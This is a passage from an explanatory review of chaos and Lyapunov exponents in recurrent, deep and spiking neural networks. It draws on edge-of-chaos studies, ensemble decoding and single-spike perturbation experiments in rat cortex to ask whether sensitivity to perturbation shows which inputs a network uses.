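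The threshold is at g = 1 because tanh has a slope of 1 near zero. Close to silence, the activity therefore changes at a rate given by the matrix V minus the identity. The eigenvalues of V fill a disc of radius g around zero, and subtracting the identity shifts it one unit left. When g passes 1, part of the disc has positive real parts, and small activity starts to grow. As it grows, tanh flattens, which keeps the activity bounded and weakens the amplification. At g = 1.1, activity near silence can grow at a rate of 0.1 per time constant τ, but once the network is on its attractor, λ₁ is about (g − 1)²/2, or 0.005. At g ≈ 2, λ₁ is 0.116, so a tiny difference doubles about every six time constants.

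In some networks the onset of chaos is more abrupt. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, replaced tanh with other S-shaped curves and found that the network jumps straight into chaos if the curve's slope has a local minimum at zero. Standard ways of choosing initial weights can also produce chaos. Chatziafratis, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Scrambling Phenomena for Randomly Initialized Recurrent Networks*, studied a simple network that feeds a single number back to itself. They proved that under one common way of choosing the weights, the probability of chaos stays above some fixed positive value, however many hidden units the network has. With much smaller weights the probability falls towards zero, and with much larger ones it approaches 1. They define chaos by pairs of runs that come arbitrarily close and separate again, over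 and over, rather than by exponents. By contrast, Vakilipourtakalou and Mou found that their networks almost always settled at a single fixed point when they received no input, so initial chaos is a possibility to check for rather than assume.

Engelken and colleagues computed the full Lyapunov spectrum of the 1988 model and found that its shape is the same for all sufficiently large networks. The attractor dimension and the entropy rate therefore grow in proportion to N. Clark later solved a problem open since 1988 by deriving the spectrum mathematically, working from an initial derivation by the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

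Even in a strongly chaotic network, the attractor dimension never exceeds a tenth of the number of units, N. As g increases, the dimension and the entropy rate first rise and then fall, while λ₁ keeps rising. At high g, most units are on the flat part of tanh at any given moment, so small changes in their input barely change their output. Perturbations then grow in fewer directions, although growth in the fastest direction still speeds up. Someone looking only at λ₁ could therefore conclude that a network is becoming more chaotic when its entropy rate is falling.

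They also found that about a third of the N units take part in the fastest-growing direction, and that which units take part changes over time. Almost any nudge that is small enough and has long enough to grow ends up in this direction. Nudging unit 12 will then produce the same pattern of response across hundreds of units as nudging unit 700, so a researcher can't tell from the pattern which unit was nudged.

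Synapse strengths in real brains have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, with many weak connections and a few very strong ones. Theory predicts that an infinitely large network with such weights is never stable at rest, however weak the coupling. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, simulated networks of 1,000 to 10,000 units and found that they are stable below a threshold coupling strength, which falls only slowly as the network gets larger. Above the threshold, λ₁ rises more gradually than it does with normally distributed weights, so it stays near zero over a wider range of coupling strengths. The attractors also have fewer dimensions. With the heaviest tails, λ₁ eventually falls again and the network seems to return to stability. Xie and colleagues list the networks' lack of training as a limitation, but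 their results show that the typical connection strength isn't enough to predict how much a network amplifies perturbations.

### Starting state and input stream

For a network that receives input, the exponents describe how fast the gap between two runs grows or shrinks when they start from slightly different states and receive the same input sequence. Engelken and colleagues gave each unit of the random network its own fluctuating input. Stronger input lowered λ₁, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension. With strong enough input, the entropy rate reached zero and runs from almost every starting state converged on the same path. This happens partly because the input pushes more units onto the flat part of tanh. The fluctuations also make successive Jacobians less alike, so a direction stretched at one step is less likely to be stretched again at the next.

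Input doesn't always have such a strong effect. When Engelken and colleagues fed noise to LSTMs with random weights, chaos decreased but λ₁ did not fall below zero. They also cite work in which time-varying input made networks of spiking neurons more chaotic.

It is tempting to describe a network with a negative λ₁ as insensitive, but it is insensitive only to its starting state. Consider a single unit that follows the rule

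hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + c xₜ

If two runs read the same inputs, the gap between them halves at every step, so the exponent is ln 0.5, or −0.69. After many steps, the state is

hₜ = c(xₜ + 0.5xₜ₋₁ + 0.25xₜ₋₂ + …)

which depends entirely on the inputs and not at all on the starting state. With c = 1,000 the unit is extremely sensitive to its input, and with c = 0 it ignores its input altogether. The exponent is −0.69 in both cases.

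An exponent gives some information about the effect of a single changed input, because once the change has entered the network it is a difference in state like any other. But it doesn't measure how large the difference was on entry, and it doesn't cover two input streams that keep differing. Vogt and colleagues illustrate this with ten starting states and two input sequences. In the stable regime, the starting state stops affecting the activity, but the activity still depends on the input sequence.

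A stable network can also have a long memory. Laurent and von Brecht fed 1,000 words of newspaper text, then only zeros, to the network they had designed to be free of chaos. After the text ended, the slowest units in the first of its two layers kept information about the words for 10 to 20 steps, and those in the second kept it for about 100. All the information in those units came from the text, since the network always decays to zero without input.

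If λ₁ is negative and the network has no other source of randomness, any differences among its long-run states must come from the inputs, but λ₁ doesn't identify which inputs the network relies on. If λ₁ is positive, some of the variation comes from the starting state, and finding out how much information about the inputs survives requires a separate measurement.

### Growth with only negative exponents

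Even a network in which every difference eventually dies out may magnify some of them first. Suppose a network has two units and the same Jacobian at every step:

A = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]]

Each unit keeps half its value, and the first also receives ten times the value of the second. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so both exponents are −0.69. A nudge of size 1 to the first unit halves at each step. The same nudge to the second unit becomes (20n × 0.5ⁿ, 0.5ⁿ) after n steps, with these sizes:

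| Steps after the nudge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the difference | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |

The difference immediately grows tenfold, but it is smaller than the original nudge by the eighth step and has nearly vanished soon after the tenth. The matrix A is *non-normal*, meaning it doesn't have a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. This allows a difference to grow as it passes from one direction into another, even though differences in every direction eventually decay.

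The QR algorithm leaves out this growth by design. If Q starts as the identity, R equals A at every step. The algorithm records the two 0.5s on the diagonal and discards the 10 above it. In the 2020 preprint of their paper, Engelken and colleagues describe such off-diagonal entries as shearing, as opposed to stretching and shrinking. If the 10 were a 0, the exponents would be the same, but neither unit would affect the other. The exponents therefore can't show whether the first unit depends on the second.

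A *finite-time exponent*, which covers only a fixed number of steps, does show the growth. For the fastest-growing direction of A, it is 2.30 after one step, 0.23 after five and −0.16 after ten. If a network produces its output two steps after the nudge, the two-step exponent matters rather than the long-run average.

Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias, in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (2016), found that large random networks with time-varying input also have a regime in which they expand some differences locally without being chaotic. The networks store a sequence of inputs best in this regime.

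Lyapunov exponents also describe only infinitesimal perturbations. Engelken and colleagues note that trained networks often have several stable patterns of activity, so a tiny perturbation dies out but a larger one may move the network from one pattern to another. Clark mentions an extreme form of this in spiking neural networks, called "stable chaos", in which infinitesimal differences shrink but removing a single spike changes all later activity.

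### What training does to the exponents

Training can remove chaos. Engelken and colleagues started with a chaotic random network of 200 units and trained it to produce a sine wave. After training, λ₁ was zero and the attractor had one dimension, because the state cycled around a single loop. A nudge along the loop shifted the timing permanently, while nudges in other directions died out.

The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, also depends on the training method. Three algorithms were used to train 500-unit networks to produce an oscillation whose frequency varied over time. Full-FORCE, which adjusts all the connections so that each unit copies the activity of a teacher network, produced a clearly more negative λ₁ than the other two. The task was the same for all three, so the exponents can't depend only on what the networks learned to do.

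Vogt and colleagues asked whether exponents can predict how well a network performs. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace*, using 60 random combinations of two training settings. The networks with λ₁ closer to zero made better predictions. This may be because differences fade slowly in those networks, so training can link an error to characters much further back, but Vogt and colleagues say this remains to be verified. In a second task, LSTMs predicted people's movements from motion-capture recordings, and good performance was instead associated with the average of all the exponents. The spectra developed their shape within the first few passes through the training data. Farid reports a partly similar pattern in the Pythia language models, where the growth rate averaged over all layers settles early in training while the rates of individual layers keep changing.

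In a follow-up, *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022), Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman acknowledged that the largest and average exponents can be only weakly related to accuracy. They trained a small network to compress whole spectra and predict accuracy from them, and the compressed versions separated accurate networks from inaccurate ones on three tasks. A spectrum contains information about how well a network performs overall, but not about which inputs it uses.

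A recurrent network that accurately models a chaotic system can't have well-behaved gradients. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2022), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved this for all the common recurrent designs, including the LSTM. As in the Lorenz system, the gradient contains the product of Jacobians that defines λ₁, so it diverges for almost every starting state that leads to a chaotic attractor. If the network settles into a stable fixed point or a repeating cycle, the gradient stays bounded. A designer can rule out chaos in advance, but the network will then be a poor model of a chaotic system. It is therefore less reassuring that people have only managed to train networks with well-behaved gradients.

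Mikhaeil and colleagues found a way to train such networks. At regular intervals during training, they replaced the hidden state with one calculated from the data, which shortens the product of Jacobians. They suggest an interval of ln 2/λ₁, the time a small difference takes to double. An LSTM trained on the Lorenz system reproduced the attractor well with an interval of 30 steps, while 5 was too short and 200 too long. The rule also worked for temperatures from a weather station in Jena, Germany, where λ₁ was 0.016 per time step, giving a doubling time of about 43 steps. Capping the gradients instead gave much worse results on both datasets.

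A network that has learned a chaotic system properly is as sensitive to perturbation as the system, so removing that sensitivity would make the network worse. But this match is a property of the network's dynamics as a whole, and it doesn't make a diverging gradient any better at identifying a single variable the network relies on.

### Ridges between classes

Classifiers provide better evidence that sensitivity can reflect what a network uses. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues trained layered networks to tell whether a point in a plane lies inside or outside a circle, and computed the largest finite-time exponent for each input. In narrow, deep networks, the high exponents formed a ridge along the circle. The direction of greatest stretching was at right angles to the ridge, so it pointed towards or away from the centre. Distance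 from the centre determines the right answer, and a researcher who nudged points near the circle in various directions would correctly conclude that the network uses this distance.

Training also seems to have adjusted the amount of stretching to the task. As Storm and colleagues added layers, the total stretching on the ridge levelled off. They explain that the network only has to stretch the small gap between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the circle into a difference of about 1 in its output.

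Storm and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with 16 layers of 20 neurons that recognised handwritten digits with 98.88% accuracy. The exponents were small or negative for typical digits and much larger in the regions between classes. The network misclassified inputs with large exponents more often, and ten separately trained networks were less certain about them. When they gradually changed the pixels of a 9 to turn it into a 4, the exponent was small at first, rose near the boundary and then fell again.

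Sensitivity is lowest for the inputs that the network classifies most confidently. Small changes to a clear 9 hardly affect the network's output, even though the pixels are the only thing that makes the network call it a 9. A researcher who tested only clear digits might conclude that the network barely uses the pixels.

The ridges gradually disappeared as Storm and colleagues added neurons to each layer, although the networks still classified the points well. A wide network can spread its inputs over so many dimensions that the output layer can separate the classes without any strong local stretching. The error fell as the networks got wider even when the hidden weights were random and they trained only the output layer. So a ridge is good evidence of a decision boundary, but we can't infer from a missing ridge that there is no boundary.

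### What an exponent says about reliance

In the circle experiment, the direction of stretching identified the relevant variable, and the exponent gave only the rate. The long-run exponents of a recurrent network are even less tied to individual variables because, as Clark notes, they stay the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. For example, replacing all the units with reversible mixtures of one another would leave the exponents unchanged. The calculation also leaves out the output weights, so a network that always gives the same answer can have the same exponents as one that forecasts the weather. An exponent therefore can't identify a variable that the network uses.

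A researcher can, however, use λ₁ to estimate the response to an arbitrary nudge. In the temperature network, a nudge of a thousandth of a degree to the third of 200 readings moved the forecast by 13 degrees. That is a 13,000-fold increase over 197 steps, or an exponential growth rate of about 0.048 per step, if we ignore how strongly a reading enters the network and how the output weights scale the state. If λ₁ is 0.048 or more, a nudge to almost any other early reading would probably have had as large an effect. If λ₁ is 0.016, as in the Jena data, an ordinary nudge would grow only about 23-fold in that time, so the response to the third reading would be far larger than expected. That would still only show that the reading influences the forecast, but it would give the researcher a reason to look at that reading in particular.

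## Whether inputs survive at and beyond the edge of chaos

If λ₁ is positive, differences in a network's starting state never die out, but information about the input may still survive. Researchers usually check this by training a simple decoder to recover the input from the network's activity. Random networks often do best on such tests near the *edge of chaos*, the boundary between networks that lose small differences and networks that amplify them. Some networks well beyond the edge also encode their input precisely, even though one extra spike changes almost all their later activity.

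### Separation and fading memory

A network that processes a stream of inputs needs two conflicting properties, which Legenstein and Maass (2005) call separation and fading memory in *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?* A network has separation if different past inputs leave it in different states. It has fading memory if its state depends only on recent inputs, so the effect of its starting state disappears. Very ordered networks have fading memory but separate inputs weakly. Chaotic networks separate inputs strongly, but they also separate starting states, so they lack fading memory.

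Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), in *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked where the best compromise lies. Each unit in their networks was either on or off. It received connections with random weights from K other units, plus a random binary input shared by all units.

Suppose two copies of such a network differ in a single unit. That unit feeds K others on average, and each of those changes its state with probability P, so one step later the copies differ in about KP units. The difference dies out if KP is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1, so the edge of chaos is at P = 1/K. More variable weights make P larger.

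Bertschinger and Natschläger kept the network's connections fixed and trained only a linear decoder, which adds up the units' states with adjustable weights. They trained it to report the parity of three consecutive inputs from some steps earlier. The correct answer depends on all three of those bits, but not on the starting state or any other input. They measured how much information the decoder's answers gave about the correct ones, at most one bit for each delay, and summed this over all delays to get a score. Scores were highest close to the edge of chaos.

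Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein got the same result in *At the Edge of Chaos* for 50 random functions of the last five inputs. They also gave each unit a rule that scaled its incoming weights up or down until P reached 1/K. Networks that started deep in the ordered or chaotic regime moved to the edge, and their parity scores rose to the level of networks that had started at the edge. This is better evidence than a comparison between different networks, because the same networks improved when only the scale of their weights changed.

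To predict which networks would do well, they used a measure called network-mediated separation:

separation = s − f − i

Here s is the average share of units that differ between two runs whose inputs differ at 10% of the steps. f is the share that still differ after a long time when two runs start in different states but get identical inputs. i is the part that comes directly from the latest input. Ordered networks score low because s is small. Strongly chaotic networks also score low, because f is nearly as large as s. The measure peaks very close to the edge of chaos.

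An experiment that changes an input and reports how much the activity changed measures only s. In a chaotic network, most of that change might have appeared even with the same input, because the run started from a different state.

### How far a signal travels through layers

The same trade-off exists in layered networks, with depth in place of time. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole et al., 2016) and *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz et al., 2017) work it out for very wide networks with random weights. Both use *mean-field theory*, which replaces the sum of a unit's many inputs with a random variable that has the same statistics.

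If the weights into each layer of N units have variance σ²/N, a small difference between two inputs has its mean square multiplied at every layer by

χ = σ² E[φ′(h)²]

where φ′(h) is the slope of the unit's response curve at its input h, and E is the average over units. If χ is below 1, the two inputs become more alike with every layer, and the distance over which their difference fades is about −1/ln χ layers. That is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers for χ = 0.99. At χ = 1, the difference no longer fades exponentially, so a signal travels furthest there.

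If χ is above 1, similar inputs become less alike, but this doesn't preserve information either. Every pair of inputs moves towards the same fixed degree of similarity, whether the two started out nearly identical or unrelated. After enough layers, the activity no longer shows which inputs were originally similar, so a decoder trained on some inputs has no basis for generalizing to similar new ones.

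Schoenholz and colleagues found that they could train networks only up to a few times the depth that a signal travels. They also found that dropout, which silences random units during training, removes the transition to chaos, because two copies of the same input then differ at every layer. The theory covers networks with random weights and no residual stream, so it describes networks at the start of training better than trained ones.

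### When the edge is not the best place

Legenstein and Maass describe an early dispute about the edge of chaos in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update by one shared rule. In 1988, Packard used simulated evolution to find rules that could determine whether more than half of the cells started as ones, and reported that the successful rules clustered at the transition to chaos. Mitchell and colleagues ran similar simulations in 1993 and found the successful rules well away from the transition. They pointed out that the task treats ones and zeros alike, so a good rule should too, but the rules at the transition favour one of the two.

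Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, found counterexamples closer to neural networks. Carroll simulated networks of 100 units with fixed random connections and trained only the decoder. In one experiment, the input was the variable x of the Lorenz system, and the decoder had to reconstruct z at the same moment. With some settings, the error was smallest just before the network became unstable, but with others it increased as the network approached instability.

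Carroll traced the increase to the network's rate of forgetting. The Lorenz system shrinks differences in some directions, so two of its states that are nearly identical now may have been far apart earlier. A network that shrinks differences more slowly than the Lorenz system still carries traces of those different pasts, which are noise for a decoder that needs only the present z. Jalan and colleagues describe a theorem with a similar condition. If the network shrinks differences at every step by more than the driving system ever does, and certain other conditions hold, there is a positive probability that the state of a large enough random network contains a complete picture of the driving system.

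In Carroll's other counterexample, which used a different input, the network followed the driving system more and more closely as it neared the edge of chaos. The error still rose because the network's signals poorly matched the signal the decoder had to reproduce. Carroll searched random settings for both kinds of case, so the study shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

Networks can also perform best slightly to one side of the edge of chaos. Haruna and Nakajima (2019), in *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos*, calculated that memory for weak inputs peaks where a network is stable with its input but would be unstable without it. *Taming the chaos gently* trained recurrent networks to produce target signals and found that error was lowest when the strength of the fixed connections was just above the threshold for chaos.

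Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness*, trained all the connections of networks with 198 recurrent units to recognise handwritten digits, shown one row of pixels at a time. Networks that started at the transition to chaos were the most accurate. Those that started slightly beyond it were still very accurate and learned faster, but accuracy fell sharply for those that started much further into chaos. This fits an earlier theoretical result they cite, that performance declines more slowly on the chaotic side of the edge than on the ordered side. Training also moved the largest Lyapunov exponent closer to zero. When they added a little noise at test time, the networks in the chaotic regime lost more accuracy than the others, so high accuracy on clean digits did not mean that the amplification was harmless.

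### A decoder for a chaotic spiking network

These studies mostly place the best performance near the edge. In *Encoding in Balanced Networks*, Lajoie, Lin and colleagues (2016) simulated networks well inside the chaotic regime, using neurons that communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, as most neurons in the brain do. Their networks had 500 to 5,000 neurons, but the decoding experiments used 500, each with about 20 incoming connections. Four fifths of the neurons excited others and one fifth inhibited them, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

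Each neuron also received its own rapidly fluctuating input signal, about as strong as the fluctuations it received from the rest of the network. The 500 signals together made up a stimulus, which Lajoie and colleagues could replay exactly. The simulation contained no other randomness, so any difference between two runs with the same stimulus came from the state of the network.

They first ran the network twice with the same stimulus and starting state, adding one spike to one neuron in the second run. The spike patterns soon differed across the whole network. By the usual reasoning, the network's activity depends heavily on that spike.

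To find out what this did to information about the stimulus, they defined the *response ensemble*, the set of responses that a network gives to one input when it starts from many different internal states. Then they measured two distances between states of the network at the same moment:

X = distance between two runs with stimulus A
Y = distance between a run with stimulus A and a run with stimulus B

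All runs started from random states. X is the typical spread within an ensemble, and Y is the typical distance between ensembles. Both settled within 10 to 50 milliseconds and then fluctuated around steady values.

Lajoie and colleagues made stimuli A and B similar either by giving some share of the neurons identical signals under both and the rest unrelated signals, or by giving every neuron two signals with a chosen correlation. In both cases, X and Y were more than two standard deviations apart as soon as the stimuli were less than 90% similar. The extra spike could move the network a long way within the ensemble for A without moving it into the ensemble for B.

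The decoder was a model of a single neuron that received only the spikes. It added them up with adjustable weights, and each spike's effect faded over about 20 milliseconds. It had to fire at least once during 1.25 seconds of activity if the stimulus was A, and stay silent if it was B. Lajoie and colleagues trained it on 50 runs with each stimulus and tested it on 50 new ones. It classified the new runs perfectly until the stimuli were about 90% similar. In an example where 90% of the neurons received identical signals, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

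### Why low-dimensional chaos leaves room

The network was strongly chaotic by its largest exponent, but only about 8% of its exponents were positive. In a network with 500 dimensions, repeated runs therefore spread out in roughly 40 directions and stay close together in the rest. If the difference between the effects of two stimuli pointed in a random direction, on average only 8% of its squared length would lie in those 40 directions, and the other 92% would lie where the runs stay close together. This is only a sketch, because the directions change from moment to moment, but it explains how a network can magnify tiny differences quickly and still keep its responses to different inputs distinct.

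Lajoie and colleagues found that the noisy directions tend to align with individual neurons. At any moment, a small group of neurons behaves differently from run to run while the others behave the same way, and which neurons are in the group changes over time. Most of the recorded spikes recurred at nearly the same time in most runs.

The connections that produce the chaos also help make spikes repeatable. When Lajoie and colleagues replaced the input each neuron received from the rest of the network with random spikes at the same average rate, the neurons' spikes became less repeatable. In the intact network, many of the spikes a neuron receives recur in every run, so its input is partly the same each time.

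They then tested which spikes the decoder relied on. Randomly shifting the spikes of its most heavily weighted neurons by up to 50 milliseconds soon reduced its accuracy to chance. Shifting the spikes of randomly chosen neurons, or of those with small weights, had little or no effect until many neurons were included. Adding a single spike to any of these neurons could presumably have scrambled the network's later activity, but the decoder's performance depended on the precise timing of only a few of them.

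In one experiment, half of the neurons received identical signals under stimuli A and B. A decoder that used only those neurons was often still highly accurate, because connections within the network had carried information to them from the other half. When random spikes replaced those connections, its accuracy fell to chance. Finding information about an input in a group of neurons therefore doesn't show that the input entered the network there.

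### The noise floor

The decoder doesn't work for every stimulus. Lajoie and colleagues weakened the fluctuations of the input signals and raised their constant part to keep the excitatory neurons firing at an average of 13 spikes per second. The weaker fluctuations made the two stimuli more similar. They also controlled the network less, so more of its exponents became positive and the spread within each ensemble grew.

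When stimulus fluctuations are weaker than a limit called the chaos-induced *noise floor*, the variability that chaos creates hides the differences between stimuli. Perfect classification became impossible when about 11% of the Lyapunov exponents were positive, which happened when the stimulus fluctuations were about 0.9 times as strong as those from the rest of the network. If the decoder used enough neurons, the limit was almost the same for similar and dissimilar stimuli. However, performance fell abruptly from near perfect to near chance for very similar stimuli, but declined gradually for dissimilar ones.

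The main experiments were not far above the floor, with a ratio of stimulus to network fluctuations of about 1.1 and 8% of the exponents positive. The stimuli also favored decoding, since every neuron had its own independent signal and the decoder could use differences in hundreds of places. Lajoie and colleagues note that correlated signals would contain less information and leave their effect to future work. Their results show that strong chaos can coexist with precise information about the input, but not that it usually does.

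### One extra spike and an unchanged estimate

Lajoie and colleagues had to search for a stable signal in a random network's activity. Boerlin and Denève (2011), in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, designed a network whose spikes are unpredictable but represent a stable quantity. The network estimates the position of a moving object, such as a mouse that a cat is chasing, from noisy sights and sounds.

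Let L be the list of log probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each possible position, given the same sights and sounds. Let G be the network's own version of the list, which a decoder builds up from the spikes. Each spike of neuron i adds a fixed pattern Γᵢ to G, and G slowly decays in between. The neuron fires only if its spike would bring G closer to L:

‖L − G − Γᵢ‖² < ‖L − G‖²

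Expanding the left-hand side turns this into

Γᵢ · (L − G) > ‖Γᵢ‖² / 2

The left-hand side now measures how well the neuron's pattern matches the remaining error. Boerlin and Denève show that this measure changes over time like the voltage of a standard model neuron. The right-hand side is the voltage at which the neuron fires.

An extra spike makes G slightly wrong. This immediately lowers the voltage of neurons whose spikes would add to the error and raises the voltage of those whose spikes would reduce it. Other neurons then correct the error, but a different neuron is now next to reach its threshold, so the timing of later spikes changes. If a spike goes missing, a neighbouring neuron fires in its place.

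When Boerlin and Denève added a single spike to a simulated network, the times of all later spikes changed. The average firing rate jumped and returned to normal within 10 milliseconds. The correlation between the disturbed and undisturbed spike trains dropped quickly, as it would in a chaotic network, but the decoded probabilities still closely matched those of the ideal observer. Across their simulations, the spread of the network's position estimates was within 2% of the best possible.

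The activity of this network is about as sensitive to one spike as it could be, but its estimate hardly depends on that spike. The reason is easiest to see with a linear readout, y = Wh, where h is the activity and W is a matrix of weights. A change Δh in the activity changes the output by WΔh, which can be zero however large Δh is. So the measured response to a perturbation can be very different in the hidden activity and at the output.

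The stability holds for this readout, but a different readout of the same spikes could be highly unstable. Boerlin and Denève call their decoder a theoretical construct that no specific part of the brain has to implement. They also built the error correction into the network's connections, so the network shows what is possible but isn't evidence about networks that learn their connections through training.

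### Chaos as a source of samples

In the networks described so far, the variability is at best harmless. Terada and Toyoizumi (2024), in *Chaotic neural dynamics facilitate probabilistic computations through sampling*, trained networks that use it. Two groups of sensory neurons, one more precise than the other, gave a network noisy evidence about which of five directions an object was in. The network output one direction at each of 200 time steps. Its task was to match how often it output each direction to that direction's probability given the evidence.

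In one example, the correct probabilities for the five directions were 0.001, 0.018, 0.684, 0.293 and 0.003. A network that always output the third direction would give the most likely answer but fail the task. A successful network outputs the third direction at about 137 of the 200 steps and the fourth at about 59. The evidence stays the same throughout and the trained network uses no random numbers, so the variation in its output must come from its own dynamics.

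Terada and Toyoizumi started their networks just on the stable side of the edge. As the errors fell during training, λ₁ rose from negative to positive, the opposite of what happened in Engelken and colleagues' sine-wave network. The task doesn't require chaos, since a regular cycle that spends the right number of steps on each direction would score just as well, but these networks became chaotic.

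When Terada and Toyoizumi slightly changed the starting state of a trained network, its later activity changed drastically, but the proportions of its outputs stayed nearly the same. The answer in this task is the whole distribution of outputs, which depends on the evidence. With the probabilities above, two unrelated runs would disagree at about 45% of steps even if both were perfect, so a researcher who compared only the output at step 150 might wrongly conclude that the answer depends on a trivial detail of the starting state.

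### Comparing two ensembles

Perturbation experiments usually lack a baseline, and the spread of forecasts within one ensemble provides one. In the temperature network, nudging the third reading moved the forecast from 12 degrees to 25. To interpret this change, a researcher could run the original and altered sequences from the same 100 starting states and compare the two sets of forecasts. If the network always starts from the same state, the researcher could instead vary the other readings by less than the thermometer's error.

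Suppose the forecasts in each set have a standard deviation of 6 degrees and the two averages differ by 0.1. Then a jump from 12 to 25 is about what one would expect between two runs of the same sequence, and the nudge has no noticeable effect. Detecting the 0.1-degree difference at two standard errors would take about 29,000 runs of each sequence. If instead every forecast in one set were within half a degree of 12 and every forecast in the other were within half a degree of 25, the third reading would have an effect that the network's amplification of irrelevant differences could not explain.

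The comparison is more relevant to reliance if the researcher replaces the third reading with an ordinary one from another year. If the two ensembles still overlap almost completely, the forecast carries little information about that reading, no matter how much single runs change. Ensembles with equal averages can still differ in their shape or in combinations of many units, so comparing averages isn't enough. Lajoie and colleagues instead trained a decoder to find any difference. But a decoder may fail because it is too weak, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what a better one could do.

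A decoder may find information that the network never uses. A linear decoder could extract the parity of recent inputs from Bertschinger and Natschläger's networks, but nothing used that parity until the researchers attached the decoder. The output weights of a trained network may likewise discard the directions in which two ensembles differ. To show that a network relies on information for its task, a researcher has to disrupt the information and find that the network's own output gets worse. Lajoie and colleagues showed such reliance for their decoder by shifting the spikes of its most heavily weighted neurons, but their simulated network had no task of its own to test.

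## Single-spike and inactivation experiments in brains

Unlike the network that Lajoie and colleagues simulated, an animal's brain performs tasks, so researchers can disturb it and see whether the animal does worse. Neuroscientists have done everything from adding one spike to one neuron to silencing a whole brain area. The best-known single-spike experiment found very strong amplification, which led to the conclusion that the exact timing of single spikes probably carries little information, the opposite of what such a result is usually taken to show.

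### Twenty-eight extra spikes from one

Neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, respond differently each time an animal receives the same stimulus. The differences could be noise or the effect of something the experimenter didn't measure, such as how alert the animal is. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues looked for a lower limit on the noise by asking what happens when one neuron fires one extra spike. If that spike causes, on average, more than one extra spike among the neurons that receive it, the disturbance grows.

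This average is the number of connections a neuron makes, multiplied by the probability that the input from one connection triggers an extra spike. Anatomical studies put the number of connections at about 1,500. To measure the probability, London and colleagues recorded from 40 neurons in the barrel cortex of anaesthetised rats, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. They injected tiny pulses of current that imitated input from other neurons, and measured how much more often each neuron fired in the next 5 milliseconds. The effect of one pulse is invisible because neurons also fire without it, but it shows up clearly over many repetitions. Each picocoulomb of charge raised the probability of a spike by 0.061, and a typical connection delivers 0.31 picocoulombs:

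0.061 × 0.31 ≈ 0.019
1,500 × 0.019 ≈ 28

One extra spike therefore causes 28 ± 13 others, whereas at the edge of chaos it would cause only one. The disturbance doesn't keep multiplying by 28, which would produce about 17 million extra spikes (28⁵) after five rounds, because extra spikes from excitatory and inhibitory neurons increasingly cancel out. It stops growing once missing spikes are as common as extra ones.

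London and colleagues then checked the estimate. They calculated that a single spike should briefly raise the firing rate of nearby neurons by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second, and delivered 13,000 pulses to ten neurons, adjusting the strength so that a pulse rarely triggered more than one spike. The rate rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds. This increase is direct evidence of amplification in a living brain, and its size is close to the prediction from separate measurements on single cells.

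### From amplification to a rate code

The next step was to calculate how much noise this amplification creates. Suppose the disturbance has stopped growing, and compare two runs with the same stimulus. Of the K neurons that send input to a typical neuron, m behave differently in the two runs during the short time over which the neuron adds up its inputs. The probability that any one of them differs is m/K. The probability that the receiving neuron differs is roughly √m × p, where p is the 0.019 from above, because m unrelated differences partly cancel. Since every neuron both sends and receives, the two probabilities must match:

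m/K ≈ √m × p, so √m ≈ Kp

The fluctuation in the neuron's voltage is proportional to √m times the effect of a single input, which is about 1 millivolt. London and colleagues used a fuller analysis that allowed for correlations between neurons to calculate a constant of proportionality between 0.08 and 0.16. With Kp at 28, the voltage fluctuates by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. London and colleagues regard these fluctuations as pure noise because they would occur even if the stimulus and the rest of the brain's activity had started out identical.

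A neuron needs a sudden jump in voltage to fire at a precise moment despite this noise. London and colleagues searched recordings from nine neurons for rises at least twice as large as the typical fluctuation. Rises fast enough for 1-millisecond precision occurred about once every three hours per neuron. Even rises fast enough for a precision of 10 to 20 milliseconds occurred less than once every 40 seconds. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably uses a *rate code*, in which the average firing rate of many neurons carries the information.

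They argue that an extra spike can radically change the pattern of activity, but that the pattern soon contains no record of which spike was responsible. Their reason is that the network's activity stays within bounds, so if differences grow in some directions they have to shrink in others, and this shrinking erases the past. They knew that many readers would instead conclude that every spike must matter because each has such a large effect.

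This is a good argument against a code in which the time of each spike has its own meaning, but a weaker argument for a rate code. Boerlin and Denève's network is also highly sensitive to one extra spike, yet its spike timing matters because each spike corrects the network's estimate. A downstream area could use the joint pattern of such spikes even though no single spike is predictable.

Spike timing can stay precise even when a network strongly amplifies small disturbances. In Lajoie and colleagues' chaotic networks, most spikes recurred at nearly the same time in most runs because a strong, rapidly changing stimulus kept driving the neurons. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, found a similar effect in a detailed simulation of rat cortex. Random release of neurotransmitter, the chemical that passes signals between neurons, made the network's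 runs diverge rapidly. But even weak input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, briefly overcame the chaos and produced reliable spike times. London and colleagues allow for such exceptions by limiting their conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and higher-order computations, and they add that fast voltage jumps may be more common in awake animals.

### Precise responses to touch

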